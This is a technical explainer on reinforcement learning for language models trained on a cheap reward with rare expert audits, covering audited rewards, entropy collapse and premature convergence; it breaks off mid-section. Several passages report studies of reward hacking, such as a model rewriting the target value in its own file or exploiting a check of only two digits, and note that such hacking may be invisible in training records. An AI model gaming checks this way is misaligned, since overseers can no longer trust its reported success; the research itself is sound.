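# Entropy collapse and premature convergence when expert audits are rare

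## Training on a cheap reward with occasional expert audits

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to improve large language models at mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the answer. But the scores people trust most are slow to get. A specialist may need hours to decide whether a proof holds or whether a program does what the client asked for, and a training run can go through millions of outputs. So a developer may train on a fast automatic score and send a small random fraction of the outputs to an expert.

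A simple statistical method can combine the two scores into one that is right on average, but a model trained on the combined score may still behave wrongly. Its behaviour may lose nearly all variety while the score is still below what it could reach (*entropy collapse*), or it may practically stop changing before it reaches the best behaviour (*premature convergence*). Either can happen before enough expert verdicts have come in.

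### Policies, rollouts and the policy gradient

The model being trained is called the *policy*. For most purposes, it is best thought of as a probability distribution that, given a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible output. A *rollout* is one output sampled from the current policy, and the *reward* is the number that scores it. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over the policy's outputs.

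Write π(y) for the probability of an output y and r(y) for its reward. The expected reward is then J = Σ π(y) r(y), a sum over all possible outputs. For a language model that sum is hopelessly long, so nobody computes its gradient (the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that J rises fastest) term by term. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a class of algorithms called REINFORCE that gets around this by sampling. The algorithm draws a rollout and moves the parameters in the direction that raises the rollout's log-probability, by an amount proportional to its reward. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), the average of these moves is exactly the gradient of J:

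∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

This is the *policy gradient*. Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible outputs, A and B, and that the policy has one adjustable number for each, called a *logit*. The probability of A is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the logits. Both logits start at 0, so each output has probability 0.5. The algorithm samples A, the reward is 1, and the learning rate, which sets the step size, is 0.1. The gradient of log π(A) is +0.5 for A's logit and −0.5 for B's, so the logits move to 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.525. With a reward of −1 it would have fallen to 0.475, and with a reward of 0 neither logit would have changed. The update uses no information about how good B is, because the policy did not produce B.

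Much current work on language models uses a variant called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and replaces each reward with its *advantage*, which in the simplest form is the reward minus the group average. Subtracting the average makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction.

### The cheap signal and the expert

The *cheap signal* is a reward available for every rollout, such as the result of an automatic test, a rating from another model, or agreement with a majority vote. It can reward something the expert would reject (a *false positive*) or fail to reward something the expert would value highly (a *false negative*).

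False positives are the better-studied kind, since a policy can learn to produce them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, use an arithmetic task called Countdown-Code, in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target value and write the result to a file, which a test then checks. The model can pass by changing the target value in its own file, which is easier than solving the puzzle. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use a more artificial task in which a small language model has to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, and the automatic check looks only at the last two digits. After the model was trained with GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of its answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

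Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, such a failure cannot be detected by monitoring the training run alone. Their argument compares two worlds with the same automatic check. Every accepted answer is correct in the first world, while some accepted answers are wrong in the second. The check returns the same rewards in both, so the whole record of training (rollouts, rewards, gradients) has the same distribution in both. A monitor that reads only this record therefore cannot tell the two worlds apart without outside information about correctness.

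An *expert audit* is a trusted verdict on one rollout. The expert can be a person or any other trusted check that takes too many resources to run on every rollout. In Li and colleagues' experiments on programming problems, it is the problem's real test suite. The *audit probability* p is the chance that a given rollout gets an audit. The whole construction depends on the verdict being correct, which Li and colleagues also explicitly assume.

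### The audited reward

Let Z be 1 if a rollout gets an audit and 0 if it does not. The *audited reward* is

audited reward = cheap + (Z/p) × (expert − cheap)

Without an audit the rollout simply keeps its cheap reward. With an audit, the difference between the two verdicts comes in as a correction, and the division by p makes it large enough to stand in for all the similar rollouts that no expert looked at. Because Z is 1 with probability p, its average is p, and so for any given rollout

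E[audited reward] = cheap + (p/p) × (expert − cheap) = expert

E[audited reward × ∇log π(y)] = E[expert × ∇log π(y)] = ∇(expected expert reward)

The first line means that the reward is right on average. The second also averages over rollouts and shows that the policy gradient is *unbiased*, so the average update is the same as if an expert had judged every rollout. This holds however wrong the cheap signal is, but it requires choosing rollouts for audit at random with known probabilities. If some rollouts are more likely to be audited than others, each correction has to use that rollout's own audit probability, and a rollout with no chance of an audit is never corrected. Li et al. and Moya et al. audit only outputs that the cheap signal accepts, which loses nothing in their settings because they assume that there are no false negatives.

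The result also applies only to the current policy. The average is over the rollouts this policy could produce and the audits they could receive. An actual update uses one particular draw of rollouts and audits and changes the policy, so the next average is over what the new policy could produce and how it could be audited.

The correction keeps the update unbiased only if the update is also linear in the reward. Li and colleagues prove unbiasedness for GRPO when it only subtracts the group's average. The common version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which breaks the proof. A huge correction on one rollout inflates its group's standard deviation, so the penalty left after the division cannot exceed a fixed bound, however large the correction was. For a Countdown-Code group with four cheating answers and four failures, audited with p = 0.28, Li and colleagues computed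 the average push on the cheating answers. It is +0.468 with no audits (training reinforces the cheating), −0.468 if every accepted answer is audited, and +0.016 with random audits and the correction. In the last case the reward is unbiased, but the update is far from the full-audit one. Applying the correction to a whole group's advantages after the division fixes this, though optimizers that rescale or clip the gradient add their own non-linearity.

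### What the division by p costs

With p = 0.28 the corrections are still moderate. Li and colleagues give a passing answer in Countdown-Code a reward of 1.2 and want a cheating one to average −0.8, so a cheating answer that an audit catches receives 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94. Experts who have to read each output for an hour will not manage 28% of them. With p = 0.001 and rewards of 0 or 1, the four possible cases look like this:

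| Case | Cheap | Expert | Reward without audit | Reward with audit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False positive | 1 | 0 | 1 | −999 | 0 |
| False negative | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Rightly rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correction of size 1 is scaled up to 1,000 but applied only once in a thousand rollouts on average. A false positive in any of the other 999 receives its full undeserved reward, and the policy updates on it. About 37% of stretches of a thousand rollouts contain no audit at all.

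The variance of the audited reward for a given rollout is (expert − cheap)² × (1 − p)/p. For a rollout that the cheap signal gets wrong, with p = 0.001, this is 999, a standard deviation of about 32 on a reward that is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. Bringing the standard error down to 0.1 would take roughly 100,000 such rollouts, about a hundred of them audited. A single audit can also change the policy drastically. In the two-output example, a reward of −999 on A at the same learning rate would take A's probability from 0.5 to less than 10⁻⁴³ in one step. An engineer could limit this by cutting the learning rate, which slows down everything else the policy has to learn, or by clipping the update, which gives up the exact average.

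The cheap signal is there to reduce variance, since (Z/p) × expert alone is already unbiased. The correction is zero wherever the two verdicts agree, so if the cheap signal is wrong on 5% of rollouts, only those 5% carry the audit noise. Without the cheap signal, every rollout that deserves a reward would carry it.

Statisticians call a helper quantity of this sort a control variate. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) used one to evaluate systems that generate text, averaging the differences between human judgments and an automatic metric instead of the judgments themselves. The audited reward uses the same method during training, while the paper used it to grade a fixed system. The paper also reports that, on a question-answering task, the metric agreed well with people about which systems were better, but its correlation with human judgments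 of one system's individual answers was only 0.31. The low correlation is the greater concern for training because a policy gradient is computed from the scores of individual outputs.

### Where the proposal comes from

Li and colleagues credit the division by the probability of being sampled to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The proposal to train an AI system on a trusted reward that appears only at random is more recent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, discusses a cleaning robot whose real objective is something like how happy the user would be after examining the result for a few hours. Nobody can provide that for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from approximations such as visible dirt. The agenda calls one version of the problem *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the system sees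 its reward on only a small, possibly random, fraction of episodes, but its performance on all of them counts. According to the agenda, the challenge is to make use of the other episodes, because ignoring them would generally make learning very slow. As a first experiment, it suggests simple control tasks with the reward shown on a random 10% of episodes.

A footnote says that this discussion draws heavily on an informal essay by one of the paper's authors. The essay appeared on the AI Control blog of Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had been writing there about a related arrangement, *counterfactual oversight*. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a copy of one of the posts, describes an autonomous system that randomly decides whether to consult a person whenever it needs human feedback. It does so with a probability of, say, 0.001%, and the person can take hours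 to answer. Whether or not it consults anyone, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. The rare consultations provide real answers for it to predict.

A companion post, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, argues for choosing which cases to label at random. If people make this choice after the system has acted, and the system cannot predict it, then the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the unlabelled ones, so a system that behaves well on the labelled cases must also behave well on the rest. The audited reward similarly depends on every rollout having the same probability p of being audited. The posts do not include the factor 1/p, because they use the verdicts to train a predictor and never directly as a scaled-up reward.

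The best-known practical result is from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano and colleagues trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. People compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these preferences, and the policy trained on its predictions. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robotics tasks.

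The reward model in the 2017 experiments spreads each human judgment over similar outputs, so the reward is smooth and the policy never receives a correction of 1,000. But the reward isn't guaranteed to be right on average. The model can be consistently wrong about a whole class of outputs, and the policy can learn to produce those outputs. The 2017 experiments kept collecting comparisons during training partly to prevent this. The audited reward is guaranteed to be right on average but is noisier, so the 2017 result doesn't show that feedback on under 1% of outputs is enough for it.

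### Policy entropy

For the robotics tasks in the 2017 paper, the researchers adjusted one setting of their training algorithm, a term that rewards the policy for staying random, because the policy might otherwise explore too little while the reward was still changing. An audited reward does not change in that sense, but the reward the policy has received so far changes abruptly whenever an audit comes in.

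The usual measure of how random a policy is, *policy entropy*, is

H = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

Entropy is zero when the policy always does the same thing and largest when all outputs are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, the natural-logarithm units that machine-learning papers mostly use. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has 0.08 bits, or 0.056 nats. For a language model, the sum over complete outputs is again too large to compute, so researchers usually compute the entropy of the model's choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) and average over positions.

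Entropy matters here because experts can only audit behaviour that the policy produces. If the policy chooses the better of two behaviours only 1% of the time and p is 0.001, an expert sees that behaviour once in 100,000 rollouts on average. The formula for the audited reward is still correct, but two results suggest that training may end in the wrong place even when the reward is right on average. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones with the same expected penalty. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues found that an unbiased correction from partial audits ended several points less accurate than the full audit it matches on average.

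## Entropy collapse: what it is and what drives it

Entropy collapse occurs when policy entropy falls to near zero while the reward is still below what the policy could have reached. Published definitions often mention only the fall. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao et al., 2025) describes a large decrease that ends at a very low level, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* describes quick convergence to a nearly deterministic model. A policy that has learned its task perfectly can fit both descriptions, so the definition also needs a condition on the reward.

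With rare audits, that condition has to refer to the expert's reward, since a policy can earn the maximum proxy reward for outputs the expert would reject. The condition also depends on what training could have achieved, which a single run can't show. The best evidence is usually a second run that kept more entropy and scored higher.

### What entropy collapse is not

If a problem has one right answer and one way of writing it, the best possible policy has an entropy of zero, so some loss of entropy is simply learning. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of complete outputs according to the verdict of an automatic check:

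H(output) = H(verdict) + P(accepted) × H(output | accepted) + P(rejected) × H(output | rejected)

Suppose the check is reliable and the policy has two correct outputs with probability 1/4 each and eight wrong ones with probability 1/16 each. Its entropy is 2.08 nats, the sum of 0.69 for whether the output is correct, 0.5 × 0.69 for which correct output it is, and 0.5 × 2.08 for which wrong output it is. If training removes every wrong output and keeps both correct ones, entropy falls to 0.69. It also falls to 0.69 if training leaves only two of the wrong outputs, although the policy then never gets the answer right.

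The average token entropy that researchers usually log is similarly ambiguous. Yu and colleagues found that wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones in all 12 trained models they compared, and the difference was clear in 10 of the 12 when they compared answers to the same questions. A model that gives fewer wrong answers will therefore tend to show lower average entropy, even if its right answers are as varied as before.

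Token entropy also counts differences in wording, so it can be high for a policy that uses one strategy with varied phrasing and low for a policy that uses several strategies with predictable phrasing. To separate wording from strategy, Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by core strategy and computed the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over groups. GTPO, one of the training methods they tested, brought token entropy close to zero early in training, yet the trained models kept 84% to 86% of their effective number of strategies. This was the largest loss of strategies among the methods at either model size, but it left the models far from using a single strategy. With GTPO, the larger model's score on a set of mathematics problems also rose from 36% to 71%.

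Reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a flaw in the proxy signal, can happen at any level of entropy. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, the check covers only the last two digits, so a policy could choose all the others at random and still pass. Collapse can also happen without hacking, as it does in experiments on problems with reliable automatic checks. The two can occur together when a policy settles on one false positive. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot then show that anything is wrong.

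### How one update changes entropy

A language model is a *softmax policy*: it has a logit z for every possible action (here the next token, or in a simplified model a complete output), and each action's probability π is proportional to e^z. If the logit of action a rises slightly, entropy changes at the rate

∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a) × (log π(a) + H)

Since H is minus the average log-probability, the bracket is the amount by which the action's log-probability exceeds the average. Raising the logit of an action that is already likely therefore lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a rare one increases it. Adding up over all actions gives the change from one small update Δz:

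ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

Here Cov is the covariance over actions drawn from the policy, which is positive if logits tend to rise where probabilities are already high.

So far this is only calculus, and it holds for small changes in the logits whatever caused them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, connect it to the reward. They assume that each action has its own separately adjustable logit. The plain policy gradient then changes the logit of an action by η π A, where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage, measured here against the policy's average reward. The *natural policy gradient*, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, removes the factor π and changes the logit by η A. Substituting these gives

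ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, π A) (plain policy gradient)

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A) (natural policy gradient)

In both versions, entropy falls when the likely actions also have above-average rewards. Language-model developers rarely use the natural gradient because it takes a lot of computation, but Cui and colleagues use its formula as a guide for methods such as GRPO, which also limit how far each update can move the policy.

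A policy with three actions illustrates the formula. It chooses X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.802 nats. The table gives the advantages when only X earns a reward of 1 and when only Z does.

| Action | Probability | Log-probability minus average | Advantage if only X is right | Advantage if only Z is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 | 0.445 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
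| Y | 0.2 | −0.808 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Z | 0.1 | −1.501 | −0.7 | 0.9 |

Each action contributes the product of its probability, its centred log-probability and its advantage. If X is right, the natural-gradient covariance is

0.7 × 0.445 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.808) × (−0.7) + 0.1 × (−1.501) × (−0.7) = 0.093 + 0.113 + 0.105 ≈ 0.312

With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.031. The exact new probabilities are 0.721, 0.186 and 0.093, with an entropy of 0.770, so the true fall is 0.032. About two thirds of the covariance comes from Y and Z, the unlikely actions that become even less likely, and one third from X.

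If Z is right, the same calculation gives −0.031 + 0.016 − 0.135 = −0.150, so entropy rises by about 0.015. It keeps rising for a while as probability moves from X to Z, then falls as Z gains most of the probability. Entropy therefore rises before it falls when a policy has to learn an initially rare answer, whereas a policy that already prefers the rewarded answer only becomes more certain.

For the plain gradient, the covariances are 0.099 and −0.032, so entropy falls by about 0.010 if X is right and rises by about 0.003 if Z is right. The signs are the same, but the changes are smaller because the factor π keeps the logits of unlikely actions from moving much. This matters most for Z, which needs to gain probability when it is right.

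### The trade of entropy for reward

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The training objective included nothing to keep entropy high. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on validation problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

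Within a run, the two were related by

R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is validation accuracy, and a and b are constants fitted to the model and its training data. The exponential of entropy can be read as the effective number of equally likely choices the policy has at each token, and it equals 1 for a policy that always does the same thing. So the formula describes a straight line, on which accuracy rises by a for each effective choice the policy gives up. When entropy reaches zero there is nothing left to give up, and accuracy stops at b − a.

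A run would get close to this ceiling well before its entropy reached zero. For a run that starts at 1 nat, the total possible gain under the formula is (e − 1)a, or about 1.72a, and the run would have made 94% of that gain when entropy fell to 0.1. Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of several Qwen2.5 models (an open family from Alibaba) and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The average error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

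That is impressive accuracy for two constants, but it doesn't show that losing entropy causes the plateau. In an ordinary run, entropy falls and accuracy rises over time, so some smooth curve will connect them even if neither causes the other. The same model can also get past the ceiling if it is trained differently. Cui and colleagues used a method called KL-Cov, which restrains updates on the small fraction of tokens with the highest covariance, to exceed the level where ordinary GRPO had stopped. It raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2, though the 7-billion-parameter model gained only 2 points. They also say that the law may not be universal, because other researchers have seen different entropy patterns with other models and training data.

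The clearest challenge comes from Jin and colleagues, who used an automatically adjusted entropy bonus to hold entropy near its initial level and found that accuracy still rose. Final entropy was 0.309 with the bonus and 0.018 without it, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was almost the same, at 45.4% and 45.0%. The gap was wider when the model had 64 attempts at each problem. It solved 73.8% of problems at least once with the bonus and 71.3% without it. This suggests that entropy collapse did little to reduce the model's ability to give a good answer, but more to reduce its ability to find one through repeated attempts. The second ability matters more for a policy still waiting for expert verdicts.

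Yu and colleagues likewise found that ranking models by entropy did not rank them by accuracy. Like Jin and colleagues, they compared models trained in different ways, while Cui and colleagues' formula relates successive checkpoints of a single run without intervention. The formula may therefore be right about such runs, but the later results rule out the stronger reading that a model can gain accuracy only by losing entropy.

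### Does covariance explain the fall?

The covariance account also has a dispute, and part of it comes from testing different formulas under the same name.

Cui and colleagues tested the plain-gradient version on Qwen2.5-7B. They treated each complete response as one action and used a simple form of GRPO to stay close to the theory. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive, as the theory predicts when entropy keeps falling. In the abstract they call this an exact match, a stronger claim than the "highly similar dynamics" they describe in the body of the paper.

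Jin and colleagues then recorded both versions of the covariance in five training set-ups for a related model. The rank correlations with the change in entropy were generally weak, and they suspect the optimizer is the reason. The derivation assumes that each update is the gradient times a learning rate, but in practice developers mostly use AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter according to past gradients. A large advantage therefore may not produce a proportionally large change in a logit. The theory also doesn't account for the fact that a real model's logits all depend on the same parameters, so an update to one token also changes the logits of many others.

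Yu and colleagues got a much better result. They tested the formula on 44 transitions between neighbouring checkpoints from 11 training runs, excluding a twelfth run that had broken down. The formula correctly predicted the direction of the change in entropy in 42 of them. The predicted sizes were also close, with a correlation of 0.97 and a typical error of about 13%. The sizes matter because predicting the direction alone would be a weak test if entropy fell in nearly every transition.

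Yu and colleagues measured how the logits had actually changed, rather than using the advantage, and put those changes into ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz). This requires no assumptions about the optimizer, because Δz already includes the effects of AdamW. They also compared checkpoints some distance apart, where the trend should be easier to distinguish from random variation than between single steps. Their result confirms that the first-order formula is accurate enough for changes of the size that occur in training. It doesn't show that rewards cause those changes as the advantage formulas describe, which is the step Jin and colleagues tested. The two findings are compatible, although neither paper tests this explanation directly and Yu and colleagues ran each training method only once.

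The better evidence for the causal claim comes from experiments that remove part of the update. When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, entropy ended at 0.015, slightly below the 0.018 of normal training. When they trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages, it ended at 0.88. The policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so positive advantages mostly make those tokens more likely, which lowers entropy.

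They also compared two ways of leaving out a small number of tokens. Leaving out randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages raised the final entropy to 0.058, while leaving out the same proportion of tokens chosen for high covariance raised it to 0.209. High covariance therefore seems to identify the tokens responsible for entropy collapse better than a positive advantage alone, even though the advantage formulas predict single steps poorly. Very few tokens have high covariance. At the first training step of one model, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

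Several ordinary training choices make the fall faster or slower:

- **Reusing rollouts.** With one update per batch, Jin and colleagues' model ended at an entropy of 0.118. With four updates on the same batch, it ended at 0.018.
- **Narrow training data.** Training on about 600 problems took entropy to between 0.02 and 0.03, compared with 0.118 for the full set of about 17,000.
- **Clipping.** GRPO stops increasing a token's probability within a batch once it has grown by a set proportion. Raising that limit from 20% to 28% left entropy at 0.54, because the lower limit had mostly been holding back rare tokens that deserved to become more likely.

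Reusing expensive rollouts and training repeatedly on the few problems an expert has time to judge are both tempting, but they would reduce entropy faster for a given number of audits.

### A search agent's run

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a small project that trained several versions of an agent to answer questions by querying a search tool, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. In the first version's logs, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The effective number of choices per token fell from 1.21 to 1.07, where 1 would mean no freedom.

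Verma describes a policy that put more of its probability on its usual phrasings, query patterns and first guesses, so the rollouts for a given question became more alike and received similar rewards. Since GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, the updates carried less and less signal, and learning stalled. No error appeared, and more training made things worse because each step reinforced the same narrow set of behaviours.

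Entropy collapse and the loss of reward differences within groups occurred together in this run, but they don't have to. Verma considers them one failure measured in two ways, yet a group in which every answer is wrong in a different way has high entropy and no reward differences.

The run is an illustration and can't establish much on its own. Verma's chapter describes the consequences without reward figures, and its entropy curve is interpolated between two endpoints taken from the logs. There is some evidence that the agent could have done better, since the fifth version kept its entropy in a middle range and reached the project's best results at step 750. That version limited updates on high-covariance tokens and also had a looser clipping limit.

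The value of 0.070 falls between two figures from Jin and colleagues, whose model ended at 0.118 in one of its healthier runs and 0.018 in a collapsed one. No standard entropy threshold defines collapse, so a developer has to look at the starting entropy, the variety of the rollouts and whether the reward could still improve.

### Which reward the policy becomes certain about

None of these experiments used an easily computed but less reliable reward on most rollouts and a correct one on a few. Cui and colleagues chose problems with reliable checks to avoid reward hacking. They argue that early sharpening is safe because the model's confident answers tend to be right at that stage. Jin and colleagues found that confidence becomes a weaker sign of correctness during training, even with reliable rewards. GRPO made their model more confident in both right and wrong answers, and the gap in confidence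 between them narrowed.

A fallible proxy reward can undermine the argument from the start. The advantage in the covariance formulas is computed from whichever reward the update uses, and on almost every rollout that is the proxy rather than an expert audit. If the policy's usual answer is wrong but the proxy marks it correct, the policy becomes more certain of that answer by the same mechanism that would strengthen a right one.

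In the three-action example, suppose the cheap signal rewards X but the expert does not, only the expert rewards Z, and neither rewards Y. The expert audits each rollout with probability 0.001. If an expert judged every rollout, the average plain-gradient update would increase entropy by about 0.003. The audited reward has the same average gradient, but the average update without an audit lowers entropy by about 0.010 and moves probability towards X.

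The rare audited updates that balance this out are too large for the covariance formula, which holds only for small steps. If an audit catches X at the beginning, with a learning rate of 0.1, the reward of −999 changes the logits of X, Y and Z by about −30, +20 and +10. The policy then produces Y more than 99.99% of the time. Y gains more than Z only because it was more likely to begin with. Although the expert was right about X, the update removes nearly all the entropy and settles the policy on an answer that neither the expert nor the cheap signal rewards.

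Clipping or a lower learning rate can prevent a jump like this, but the slower drift between audits remains. At the same learning rate, a thousand rollouts without an audit would take X from 0.7 to about 0.993 and Z from 0.1 to about 0.003, while entropy fell from 0.80 to about 0.05. An expert could then expect to see Z about once in 300,000 rollouts, down from about once in 10,000 at the start. A lower learning rate would slow this drift, but only by slowing all learning.

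## Premature convergence: how a policy stops learning too early

In the three-action example, a thousand rollouts without an audit left the right answer with a probability of about 0.003. The policy has converged prematurely if it can't recover from there; otherwise, the lack of audits has only delayed its learning.

A policy can stop learning too early in two ways. It can reach a *plateau*, where the average update still points towards the better behaviour but is too small to get there in a reasonable time. Plateaus occur even with exact gradients. The policy can also *commit*, when a chance series of samples makes one action so likely that the policy hardly ever samples the others again. In either case, the policy can end up in a *basin*, a region of policies that training does not leave within its budget.

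Most of the theory is about *bandits*, which are problems with a single decision, a fixed set of actions called *arms*, and a reward for each arm. A language model that answers a prompt and then receives one reward fits this description if each complete output counts as an arm.

### Plateaus

The reason for plateaus is visible in the gradient of a softmax policy. If the logit z of action a rises slightly, the action's own probability rises at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)), and the probability of every other action b falls at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the effect on the expected reward J:

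∂J/∂z(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a) × (r(a) − J)

The bracketed term is the action's advantage, which is what the update should depend on. But the update is also multiplied by π(a), so an excellent action that the policy rarely chooses gets a very small update.

Suppose a policy has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and it chooses the better one with probability 0.005. The gradient for the better action's logit is 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.005. At equal probabilities it would be 0.25, fifty times as large. The table shows how many exact gradient steps the policy needs to raise the better action's probability to 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1. For comparison, it also includes the natural policy gradient, which removes the factor π(a).

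| Starting probability of the better action | Steps with the plain gradient | Steps with the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 125 | about 30 |
| 0.005 | about 1,050 | about 53 |
| 0.0005 | about 10,070 | about 76 |

With the plain gradient, a starting probability ten times smaller means roughly ten times as many steps. Starting from 0.005, the policy takes almost half of the 1,050 steps to reach 0.01. Once it has reached 0.5, it needs only about 66 more to reach 0.9. The reward therefore stays nearly flat for most of the run and then rises suddenly, and someone watching the flat part would have little reason to expect the rise. The number of steps is also inversely proportional to the difference in reward, so if the better action's reward were only 0.1 higher, the 1,050 steps would become about 10,500.

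All of this assumes exact gradients, which real training runs don't have. At a probability of 0.005, the policy produces the better action once in 200 rollouts on average. If GRPO samples groups of eight, 96% of the groups won't contain it. Every reward in those groups is 0, so they produce no update.

Plateaus can be much longer when a task requires a series of decisions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem in which the policy moves between states and has at most three actions in each. The conditions are favourable in several ways. The gradients are exact, all actions start out equally likely, and every state is equally likely to be the starting point. Even so, the plain softmax gradient with learning rate η needs at least

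(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and γ is the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. The theorem requires γ to be above 0.96 and η to be below (1 − γ)²/5. It also requires the number of states to be at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶, which for γ = 0.97 is about 1.4 billion times that constant.

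The enormous exponent comes from a chain of key states that depend on one another. Ignoring constant factors, each state takes at least the time of the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion steps.

The researchers designed this worst case to be slow, but it shows that exact gradients and a varied starting policy don't guarantee a reasonable training time. It doesn't apply to a model that gives one answer and gets one reward, because such a task has no chain. An agent whose early choices are rewarded only after many later ones is closer to the construction, though the formula doesn't predict how long such an agent would take to train.

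### When the rewards for a prompt hardly vary

For language models, the more relevant result is in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). It gives an upper bound on the gradient of the expected reward V for a single prompt x:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L G × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

L is the length of the output in tokens, and G measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters. The standard deviation is over the outputs the model would currently give to that prompt. If nearly all of them earn the same reward, the gradient nearly vanishes, whether that reward is high or low. The same holds at the start of each iteration of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that clips its updates much as GRPO does.

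In the two-action example, the bound is loose. When the better action's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.5 to 0.07. This lowers the bound by a factor of less than four, while the actual gradient falls by a factor of fifty. The theorem is still useful because it applies to real networks, in which all logits share the same parameters.

Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the seven datasets, a considerable number of prompts had poor average reward and almost no variation in reward. Reinforcement learning did little to improve the reward on these prompts, but supervised finetuning, which trains the model directly on example answers, improved it much more. The Adam optimizer did not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient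 of a whole batch, so a prompt with almost no gradient of its own still contributes almost nothing. Learning was also extremely slow in controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration as an explanation.

Higher learning rates, a higher sampling temperature and entropy regularization were all inadequate. A short phase of supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, finetuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after finetuning on all of them. A few good examples can apparently give the policy enough variation in reward to learn from.

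The 2023 paper sets aside the case of a policy with nearly deterministic outputs as unlikely for language models outside extreme cases. Cui and colleagues later observed entropy collapse, which makes this assumption harder to accept, since a model may well start with sufficiently varied outputs and lose that variety during training.

With rare audits, the variation that matters is in the expert's reward. The noise from the audits adds nothing to the average gradient.

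### Commitment in a two-armed bandit

With exact gradients, the natural gradient crossed the plateau in 53 steps instead of 1,050. It can behave very differently when the gradients are estimated from samples, so it may not be a remedy in practice.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show this with a bandit that has only two arms and no noise. The better arm always pays 1 and the worse one always pays 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the better arm with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Before each update, the algorithm subtracts a *baseline* b from the reward, a number that does not depend on the chosen arm and so leaves the average update unchanged. The estimate of the natural gradient is then

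- (1 − b)/q if the policy draws the better arm, which has probability q
- b/(1 − q) if the policy draws the worse arm, which has probability 1 − q

Its average is (1 − b) + b = 1 for any b and q. The estimate is unbiased, and on average every update moves θ towards the better arm by the same amount.

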